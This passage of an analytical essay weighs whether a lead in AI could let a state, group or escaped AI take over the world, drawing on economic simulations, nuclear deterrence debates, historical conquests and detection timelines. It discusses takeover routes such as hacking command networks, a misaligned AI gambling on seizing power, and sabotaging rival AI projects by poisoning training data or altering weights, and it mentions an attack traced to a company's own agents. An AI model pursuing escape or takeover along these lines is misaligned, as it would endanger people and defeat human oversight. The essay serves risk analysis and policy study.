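| $\mu$ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If $\lambda_x$ is −0.14, for example, copying alone halves the technology gap in five years.

A positive $\lambda_x$ represents an intelligence explosion. In that case, the gap widens whatever the other values in these ranges are. But it can also widen when $\lambda_x$ is negative. Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use improves the technology, while copying works against both. Suppose there is plenty of hardware and the technology gap stays fixed for a while. The gap in use then settles at $\rho\,\Delta x/|\lambda_z|$, where the push from better technology balances the others' catching up. A gap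 in use of that size pushes the technology gap up faster than copying closes it if

$$\beta\rho>|\lambda_x||\lambda_z|$$

If hardware is scarce, a bloc can use only as much AI as its chips allow. The leader then widens its lead by earning more, buying more hardware and learning from the extra use. With quick investment, this loop is stronger than copying if

$$\beta\mu>|\lambda_x|(|\lambda_h|-\mu)$$

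A shortage of chips can help either the leader or its rivals. In one of Sytsma's examples, all three $\lambda$ values are −0.15, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.05. With unlimited hardware the gaps widen, because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. With scarce hardware they shrink, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. But if the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, its lead would widen despite the shortage.

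### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader's initial advantages began to fade after three months to two years. The table shows the share of runs in which the gaps shrink and the share in which the leader's income per person reaches a hundred times the follower's.

| Length of head start | Gaps shrink, quick investment | Gaps shrink, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, quick investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
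|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gaps widen so slowly that the leader's income is only about 30% higher on average after 20 years. Calling a lead decisive in 80% of cases would be misleading, because in many of them hardly anyone would notice the difference.

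A hundredfold gap, by contrast, would be enormous. If the two blocs had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend as much each year as the follower earned in ten years. But the model measures income per person, so the same gap would give a small country a smaller share of world output. With a hundred times everyone else's income per person, the United States would produce about 80% of world output, while a country of ten million people would produce about 11%.

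Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive $\lambda_x$. In another 80, the leader wins by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the last two by learning from wider use of its AI. When $\lambda_x$ is positive, the gap takes about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold. According to Sytsma's own summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a few of these runs take only three years, and the median without an intelligence explosion is about 14.5 years.

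These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. Every value of $\lambda_x$ from −0.30 to 0.50 is equally likely, so 62.5% of the draws are positive before the simulation begins. No run with a positive value can end with the gaps shrinking. The 96% figure mostly reflects the same choice.

Looking at the two kinds of run separately is more informative. A hundredfold gap appears in roughly 78% of runs with self-reinforcing technology (about 2,500 positive draws) and 5% of runs without it (about 1,500 negative draws). Someone who thought self-reinforcing technology was only 20% likely would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time, instead of the 51% that Sytsma found overall. The model gives reason to think that the outcome depends on self-reinforcement, but it provides no evidence about how likely self-reinforcement is.

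The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software doubles in quality about every six months and that automating AI research would make this roughly four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after others copy its advances. There is some evidence for the first fraction, but Sytsma chose both for simplicity. If the leader kept only an eighth of its extra speed, the upper limit would be about half as high.

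### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income had reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on chips with measures to slow the leader's data-centre construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevents a hundredfold gap that would otherwise appear within the 20 years.

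| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial probably averts few hundredfold gaps because it lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, while the positive draws run up to 0.50. It can therefore turn self-reinforcement into catching up in about 12% of those draws, which is almost exactly the share of hundredfold gaps it averts. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would presumably work more often, so these results don't necessarily mean that little can be done about an intelligence explosion once it has produced a large gap.

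The figures without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. They also rest on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person can impose the policy. It might be able to do this if it supplied machines the leader couldn't replace, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

Acting earlier helps, especially against an intelligence explosion, where strong denial averts about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower starts early. Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength. That seems doubtful without an explosion, where strong denial averts about three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial begun at the same time.

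The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It has only two blocs, so the follower can't find new allies as it falls behind. Neither side can use force, although a follower might prefer to attack while it still had a fifth of the leader's income rather than wait until it had a hundredth. The model also assumes that AI always does what its operators want, so the leader can't lose control of the system that put it ahead.

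The values also stay the same for 20 years, whereas $\lambda_x$ would fall once AI software progress slowed, perhaps long before the gap reached a hundredfold. Copying might also speed up as the gap widened, because there would be more to copy. Sytsma notes that this could turn endless divergence into a very large but limited gap.

### Ten years or a few months

What Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion is much slower than a fast transition. A lead that takes ten years to become a hundredfold advantage doesn't show that a leader could dominate the world economy within months. At the highest value of $\lambda_x$ in the simulations, self-reinforcement alone takes almost four years to turn a twofold gap into a hundredfold one. To do it in six months, $\lambda_x$ would have to be about 3.8, more than seven times as high. Because the simulations didn't test values that high, they don't rule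 out a faster path to dominance either.

The main reason to expect a slower path to dominance is that building factories takes longer than improving software. Binder points out that if the economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. At that pace, a hundredfold advantage would require a head start of more than six and a half years. A leader could become dominant within months only if new technology let factories and robots double in weeks. Otherwise it would have to hold off its rivals for years after its AI had pulled ahead.

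A short transition could still determine who becomes dominant later. In Sytsma's simulations, a three-month head start leads to a hundredfold gap in about four runs out of ten. But at the average strength, that head start initially makes the leader's technology only about 13% better than the follower's. The model leaves out luck, so this small lead can grow undisturbed for ten years, whereas in reality one good discovery by the follower could erase it in the first month.

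A leader may also need much less than a hundredfold advantage. The notes to Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggest that producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Economies have typically taken about 30 years to double, and their technology improved over that time. But an automated economy can double just by building more of the machines it already has, as it does in Binder's calculation. It would then have twice as many weapons as its rival, but not more advanced ones.

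## Whether a technical lead can overcome armed states

A leader that produced most of the world's goods would still face other governments with armies, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. To take over the world, it would have to destroy those forces, frighten the governments into obeying, or win over their military commanders. It would also have to do this before the runner-up caught up.

### The case for military dominance

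Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument that superior AI could defeat any army. In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, he imagined a billion AI scientists making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, while superhuman hackers crippled the enemy's forces. He thought armies without superintelligence would clearly be hopelessly outclassed within years.

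Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his count, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Guided bombs, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft were enough to produce this result. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

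At the tenfold pace Aschenbrenner assumes, a three-year lead would be long enough, as in Kokotajlo's calculation about the industrial era, but a six-month lead would not. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore requires a much faster pace or a shortcut such as hacking. The economic growth he forecasts, in the tens of percent a year, is also too slow to provide that pace. At 30% a year, an economy takes more than two and a half years to double.

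The Gulf War is also an example of winning a battle rather than taking over a country. The coalition spent over five months moving forces to the region and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground campaign began. The war left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled for another 12 years. When American troops invaded in 2003, they took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought insurgents for years.

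Later writers have added to the list of possible weapons. Amadori and colleagues mention "fog-of-war machines", which would make all information about a battlefield untrustworthy. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a single "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Neither exists, so it is hard to say how long either would take to build.

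### What nuclear weapons can prevent

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find the quietest submarines, and swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

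Fearon starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but neither China nor the United States could safely invade it. Without nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a war between great powers is like a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and few governments care about anything more than their own survival.

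A leader could escape this auction only by removing its rival's ability to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described three ways to do so in a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The leader could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever it launched.

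Destroying every weapon requires extreme reliability. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers on submarines and trucks, and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attack destroys all of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For a 99% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.99% per launcher. A single surviving submarine would be a disaster, since one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

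Missile defence could intercept some of the surviving warheads, but it would also have to be very reliable to stop them all. If 15 warheads were left and the defence stopped each independently with 90% probability, the chance of stopping all of them would be about 21%.

In practice the chances wouldn't be independent. One flaw in a rival's software might disable all its launchers together, but a decoy that fooled the attacker's sensors could save dozens of them. The attacker can't know beforehand which will happen, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no test data.

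The rival can also make the problem harder, often cheaply. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting and building dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy points out that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. Fearon expects that if missile defences became nearly perfect, states would smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's country, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. He also mentions a colleague's idea of hiding missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal, where no foreign navy could hunt them.

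Hacking the command network looks more promising for the leader, since it needs neither thousands of missiles nor a map of the ocean. But Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the leader would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government while the network was down. States can keep their most important systems off outside networks and use printed code tables for their orders. They could also copy the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to make retaliation possible even after an attack killed the leadership. That would make deterrence harder to defeat but accidental nuclear war more likely.

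### Whether anyone can say what superintelligence couldn't do

Aschenbrenner could reply that all these obstacles are based on what people know about weapons today. He expects "completely new paradigms", perhaps including a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon answers that a debate in which AI may do anything physics allows is like Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He accepts that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat deterrence, but finds such a power fanciful. He also thinks any intelligence would face some limits. For instance, no AI could predict a general's plan of attack if it was chosen by a private coin toss.

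Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them to gorillas wondering how people might defeat gorillas. The comparison is a fair warning against complacency, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could find a way to disarm people. In a commentary, LawAI accepts that Aschenbrenner may be right, but notes that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

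Fearon's case is much stronger against a leader that needs to be confident of success than against one willing to gamble. His argument about testing shows that a government couldn't know its strike would work, but not that the strike would fail.

Nuclear deterrence also does little to protect most countries, which have no nuclear weapons and may have no nuclear-armed ally willing to risk its own cities for them. Fearon himself expects that AI could help a state seize territory from such countries, or marginal territory from a nuclear power. But he guesses that better targeting would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground.

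Even a nuclear power could lose most of its influence without being invaded. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper about how China might respond to an American lead, counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power or the country is no longer a great power. Nuclear weapons could well prevent an invasion meant to remove the Party. They offer much less protection against losing great-power status through slower growth, because a threat to start a nuclear war over another country's economic growth wouldn't be very credible. A country that outgrew all others could end up with nearly all the world's wealth while a few nuclear states stayed independent, which would fall short of world takeover.

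Deterrence may work differently again if the leader is an AI that has escaped control. It would have no cities or citizens to lose, and its copies may be running in the data centres of the countries that want to destroy it. Sotala's argument implies that it would still have to avoid a nuclear war until it could keep its computers running on its own.

### From a design to a working weapon

An AI might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make it. Fearon gives the example of a brilliant idea for drone swarms, which would require factories, a production process and many small decisions about both, and then an army that has learned to use the drones. Better research would speed up only part of this. If automated industry takes about a year to double, as in the calculations in the previous section, a leader six months ahead couldn't expand production very far before its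 rival had the same designs.

How much time a military plan takes therefore depends on how much of it is software:

| Plan | Physical work needed | Would rivals notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Find launchers in existing satellite and signals data | Very little | Probably not |
| Hack the command network | Little, plus a follow-up attack | Perhaps only once it begins |
| Track every submarine | Sensors and underwater drones across the oceans | Yes |
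| Shoot down all missiles | Thousands of interceptors or more | Yes |
| Overwhelm an army with drones | Factories, transport and trained units | Probably |

Winter-Levy is most concerned about plans that need little construction. The United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, so a better AI could suddenly extract much more information from them. A rival unaware of this would have no reason to move its launchers. By contrast, nobody could fill the oceans with sensors in secret. He thinks the danger depends on whether AI provides a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, and that a fast transition could open "windows of vulnerability".

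But he also expects armies to be slow to use what AI gives them. Officers have to test a system, rewrite their procedures and persuade a head of government to trust it, and they will be especially careful if a mistake could lead to nuclear war. An AI acting by itself, or a leader who had already replaced the officers, could skip some of these steps.

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked several airfields there. Fearon cites this as evidence that smuggling weapons into an enemy's country works, which supports his view that a nuclear state could always find a way to retaliate. However, the drones hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the attack is also modest evidence that cheap drones can damage a nuclear force. Ukraine's president said the attack had taken more than a year and a half to prepare. Much of that work was moving equipment and avoiding detection,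 which faster research wouldn't have shortened much.

### Why the United States didn't use its monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't take over the world. People often cite this as evidence that a large military lead doesn't lead to takeover. Whether it is good evidence depends on why the United States held back, and there are several explanations.

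The simplest explanation is that the United States had too few bombs. It had about a dozen in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. If this explanation is right, the American monopoly wasn't a decisive strategic advantage. The same could happen to a leader in AI whose best weapons were drones or interceptors. It wouldn't happen with hacking tools, because a leader can copy software as soon as it has written it.

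American leaders also didn't want to conquer the world. Winter-Levy says they didn't want another war or the reputation of an aggressor. Others, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, so the idea was available. A democracy that led in AI might well show similar restraint, but we can infer very little from this about what a dictator or a misaligned AI would do.

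Even a president who wanted conquest would have needed other people's support. Winter-Levy reports that leaders doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and American soldiers were already demanding to go home. Grace writes in comments on her summary of Bostrom's chapter that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group inside it would have found this hard. AI could remove the need for support by replacing the people who might refuse, as plotters would try to do when seizing their own state.

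Finally, after conquering the largest country in the world, the United States would have had to occupy and govern it, and search it for weapons laboratories indefinitely. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority in Vietnam and over the Taliban, and lost both wars. But AI might make occupation much easier. Aschenbrenner describes how millions of police robots and constant surveillance could keep a dictator in power at home. An occupying army could use the same machines abroad, though it would first have to build them and move them there.

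The monopoly didn't even produce an agreement on American terms. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities everywhere under an international authority whose decisions no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused. A commenter under Grace's summary attributes the refusal to the communist countries being outvoted in the United Nations. The Soviet Union built its own bomb instead, with some help from its spies, and the United States didn't go to war to stop it.

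So the case is strong evidence against the idea that owning a uniquely powerful weapon is enough for takeover. It is much weaker evidence about a leader that has plenty of weapons, doesn't need human soldiers and wants to rule.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

The Spanish conquests are the favourite example of those who think a technical lead can overcome armed states. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a huge one without anything close to godlike technology.

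Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520, but he returned and conquered the city the following year. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months before having him killed.

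Kokotajlo doesn't think steel, horses and guns alone can explain Cortés's conquest of Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have done it. He guesses that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on earlier expeditions while their opponents had never met anyone like them. He argues that an AI might have a similar advantage over people, and so might need only somewhat better technology to overcome them.

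The obvious objection is that local allies did most of the fighting. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a longstanding enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox also helped the Spaniards, spreading through Mexico before the final attack and killing the emperor who had succeeded Cortés's hostage. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that was under way when Pizarro arrived.

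Replying to a version of this objection under Grace's summary, Kokotajlo wrote that an AI would have human allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. The Spaniards' allies in Mexico thought they were using the Spaniards against the Aztecs, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies. A government at war today might accept an AI's help for similar reasons.

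This is a good reply about the allies, but it makes takeover depend on existing conflicts and on allies who misjudge the danger. Modern governments could also consult their own AI, perhaps only months behind the most advanced systems, whereas the Tlaxcalans had nobody who knew Spain to consult.

Kokotajlo took the objection about disease more seriously. He first added a caveat that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. His best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean with about a thousand European soldiers at a time. Neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. However, he was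 trying to control trade rather than conquer empires. He also hadn't completed his plan by 1513, contrary to Kokotajlo's claim. His attack on Aden failed that year, and he secured Hormuz only in 1515.

Even on Kokotajlo's reading, some features of the conquests don't apply to AI. The Aztecs and Incas had no way to harm Spain, whereas a nuclear state could destroy its attacker's cities. The conquerors also had plenty of time, because no rival was about to catch up with them. Cortés needed more than two years to take Tenochtitlan, and the Spaniards needed four decades to crush the last Inca resistance. Whoever had a six-month lead in AI would have to work much faster.

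It is harder for sceptics to dismiss the finding that the conquerors succeeded despite being bitterly divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in Peru. Disunity within the leading group may therefore do less to prevent a takeover than one might hope, at least when all its members want to be on the winning side.

### Would the holder use its advantage?

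A leader might have a decisive advantage and not use it. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust the report enough to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, which most people would refuse to do.

Bostrom lists what might hold a human organisation back from a takeover in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. People usually don't want unlimited resources, and they often follow moral rules instead of choosing whatever has the best expected result. They may also be confused about what they can do, disagree with one another or decide that a takeover isn't worth what they would lose. He thinks these things would be less likely to hold back a superintelligent AI, which might have no moral objections or internal disputes and might know its own strength much better.

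Attitudes to risk could make an especially large difference. Suppose failure means losing everything, and success is worth $V$ times what the leader has now. A leader that cares only about the average result gambles whenever its chance of success is above $1/V$. A president who thinks ruling the world would be twice as good as the status quo would need a chance above 50%. An AI that wants to turn as much matter as possible into some particular thing might value success at a million times its present position. Any chance above one in a million would be enough for it, so it wouldn't need the near-certainty that Fearon considers unattainable.

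This argument depends on the AI having limitless goals. An AI with modest goals, or one that expected its position to improve if it waited, would have much less reason to gamble.

A small group of people would probably be more willing than a state to gamble on taking over the world, but less willing than an AI. Its members would have ordinary human wants, so most would dislike an even chance of ruling the world or dying. But they wouldn't have to persuade a parliament or an army, and people who have already broken the law to gain power may expect prison if they stop.

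Restraint also gets harder as a lead runs out. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949 and remained a great power. But a leader in AI might fear that a rival left alone would attack it later, as the leader does in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, and so strike first even if it had no wish to rule anyone. Or it could use its advantage as a threat to get an agreement, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would do with China.

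### From anarchy to hierarchy

Scholars of international relations call the present world order anarchic because no authority stands above states. In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy, an idea they credit to the political scientist Maurizio Tinnirello. If that state could also prevent any challenge to its position, the hierarchy would be a singleton. They add that an AI that escaped control might end up at the top instead.

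They mention this change only briefly, as part of a broader argument against racing. They argue that if a country races to superintelligence, a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. States also risked defeat and war in earlier arms races, but weapons such as rifles and battleships couldn't take power from the countries that built them.

A country has to trade speed against safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Hurrying also makes it more likely to frighten its rivals into attacking. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis even if no such strike was possible. So the doubts that make a deliberate attack unattractive don't remove the danger of war.

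They have similar doubts about Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate China or disarm it with acceptable losses. The American government would also have to use its dominance to make AI safer. They note that an American monopoly could just as well help someone become a dictator in the United States.

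Their paper surveys other people's arguments and doesn't estimate how likely any of the three risks is. They see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could cause one. As a modest alternative, they suggest that countries share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want a rogue Soviet officer to start a war. Sharing AI control methods would make it less likely that an AI ends up at the top of the hierarchy, but it wouldn't help prevent a state from getting there.

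## Whether others can notice and respond in time

A leader with the means to take over the world would still need time to do it, and others could use that time to stop it. The outcome depends on three durations. The leader's conversion time is how long it needs to turn better AI into control over its rivals. Its lead is how long the runner-up needs to reach where the leader is now. The response time is how long others need to notice what is happening, decide what to do and act effectively. A takeover can succeed only if the conversion time is shorter than both the lead and the response time.

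All three periods begin on the day the leader starts trying to gain control. If others have begun to respond before then, only their remaining response time counts. The comparison also slightly favours the runner-up, which may need more time to prepare a defence after it catches up, as the laggard does in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model.

### New weapons or software alone

Suppose the leader plans to overwhelm its rivals' armies with new weapons. At today's pace, this would take ten years of research, two years to build factories and produce the weapons, and a year to deploy them with trained units. If AI makes the research a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the research takes about five weeks. The whole plan still takes more than three years, about a quarter of the original thirteen, and even instant research would save only another five weeks.

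Now suppose taking control requires only software. The leader must find flaws in the networks that run its rivals' armed forces, power grids and governments, and write programs to exploit them. This work would take two years at today's pace but takes the leader about a week. Breaking in and taking control takes three more weeks. The table compares the two cases, using invented figures.

| | New weapons | Software alone |
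|---|---|---|
| Research, a hundred times faster | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| Everything else | 3 years | 3 weeks |
| Conversion time | 37 months | 4 weeks |
| Lead | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time for others to notice | 3 months | 4 weeks |
| Time to decide | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Time to act | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Response time | 21 months | 8 weeks |
| Does the leader finish in time? | No | Yes |

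With new weapons, the leader fails on both counts. With software alone, it finishes four weeks before anyone can stop it, even though the others respond much faster than in the first case. If a warning led the others to start responding five weeks before the leader made its move, they would finish a week before it did.

A leader could also combine the two plans by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects and then building factories. In the example, it would have to hold the runner-up back for about two and a half years while the other governments stayed passive. Software alone is unlikely ever to be enough, since a leader that had disabled a rival's command network would probably need to follow up with a physical attack.

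### What speeds up and what doesn't

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. If a century of inventions arrived in ten years, it would be as if everyone lived through a normal century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Hurried decisions may also be worse. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the American government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

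Rules cause some delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster research doesn't shorten a notice period, but a government that expects an emergency can change the rule beforehand.

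Responders would have AI too, and how much it helped would depend on the threat. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both happen at AI speed in cybersecurity. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Even in cybersecurity, an AI could find a flaw in minutes, but hospitals and ministries might not install the fix that day.

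### Why nobody might notice

Satellites can photograph a new missile base, but they might not detect an intelligence explosion driven by software, because the AI could improve while running in the same data centres and using about the same amount of electricity. Companies also use new AI systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. According to Chan and colleagues, existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what the company has to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and differ from one company to another.

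They suggest that governments require standard reports to officials and outside auditors, covering three kinds of information:

- To judge how likely an explosion is, officials would need to know what holds research back, such as long training runs or a shortage of computing power. They would also need to know how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers.
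- To notice that one has started, they would need to know what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- To judge whether people are still in control, they would need to know how a company decides to give AI a larger role in its research, who supervises the AI, and what incidents have occurred.

Governments could go further and require independent tests before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside the company. Chan and colleagues mention two American models for this: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks. They think the strictest requirements should apply to companies whose AI is best at AI research.

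How often companies report would matter a great deal, because a quarterly report from late in an intelligence explosion could be badly out of date when it arrived. Auditors inside the company could raise the alarm sooner if they were allowed to and knew whom to contact. But METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate whether progress had doubled, and still gave a wide range.

Reports to one government also wouldn't warn the others. If that government led the project itself, or a faction within it planned to take over, the officials receiving the reports might themselves be the threat.

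Two incidents in 2026 show how long it can take for news to reach the people who need it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September.

If research ran at a hundred times today's pace, a week would bring almost two years of progress and 84 days would bring 23 years. Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay. Both also involved another organisation's computers, whereas progress that stays inside a company has no victim to report it.

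### Laws that take longer than the transition

If governments learned of a leader's advance and responded with new laws, those laws would probably come too late, judging by how long recent ones have taken to apply after their approval.

| Law | Approved | Applies from | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About a year |
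| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | In force August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 40 and 48 months |

The EU planned to apply most of its duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 but postponed them in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported. In Britain, the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

In Chan and colleagues' central case, 17 months pass between full automation and a tenfold pace. Even if legislators passed a law on the first day, it would take effect a year into that period if it had New York's delay. The EU's delay is more than twice as long as the whole period. If the transition took six months, only a law with a delay like California's could take effect before the transition ended, and California's law requires transparency rather than a halt.

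In a fast transition, governments would have to rely mostly on powers they already have. Chan and colleagues recommend that they prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. Officials could write emergency plans, rehearse them in war games, and arrange for data-centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs on request. They might then be able to order some measures that would otherwise require a new law.

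Such powers would also help someone planning a takeover. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. If the favoured company were already leading, it could extend its lead this way without attacking anyone.

### The threat of sabotage

A government can't give orders to a foreign project, but it may be able to damage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter such attempts. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would have reason to act whether it expected its rival to keep control of the AI or lose it, because either outcome could threaten the state's survival.

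The sabotage would start small and get more severe if the project continued. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Hackers or bribed employees could then secretly spoil training data or alter a model's weights, so that the model turned out worse than expected. If this failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

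Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage of a rival's AI project would come before the AI was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it doesn't matter much whether the victim can identify the saboteur (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). They compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The threat of sabotage may deter the leader from trying to gain control. If it doesn't, sabotage can still change the three durations. A six-month lead disappears if sabotage delays the leader by six months while the runner-up keeps working. But this depends on four conditions, and critics have questioned each of them.

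**Rivals must be able to see the project.** Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would require little more than a security flaw unknown to the makers of Slack or the iPhone. They also expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

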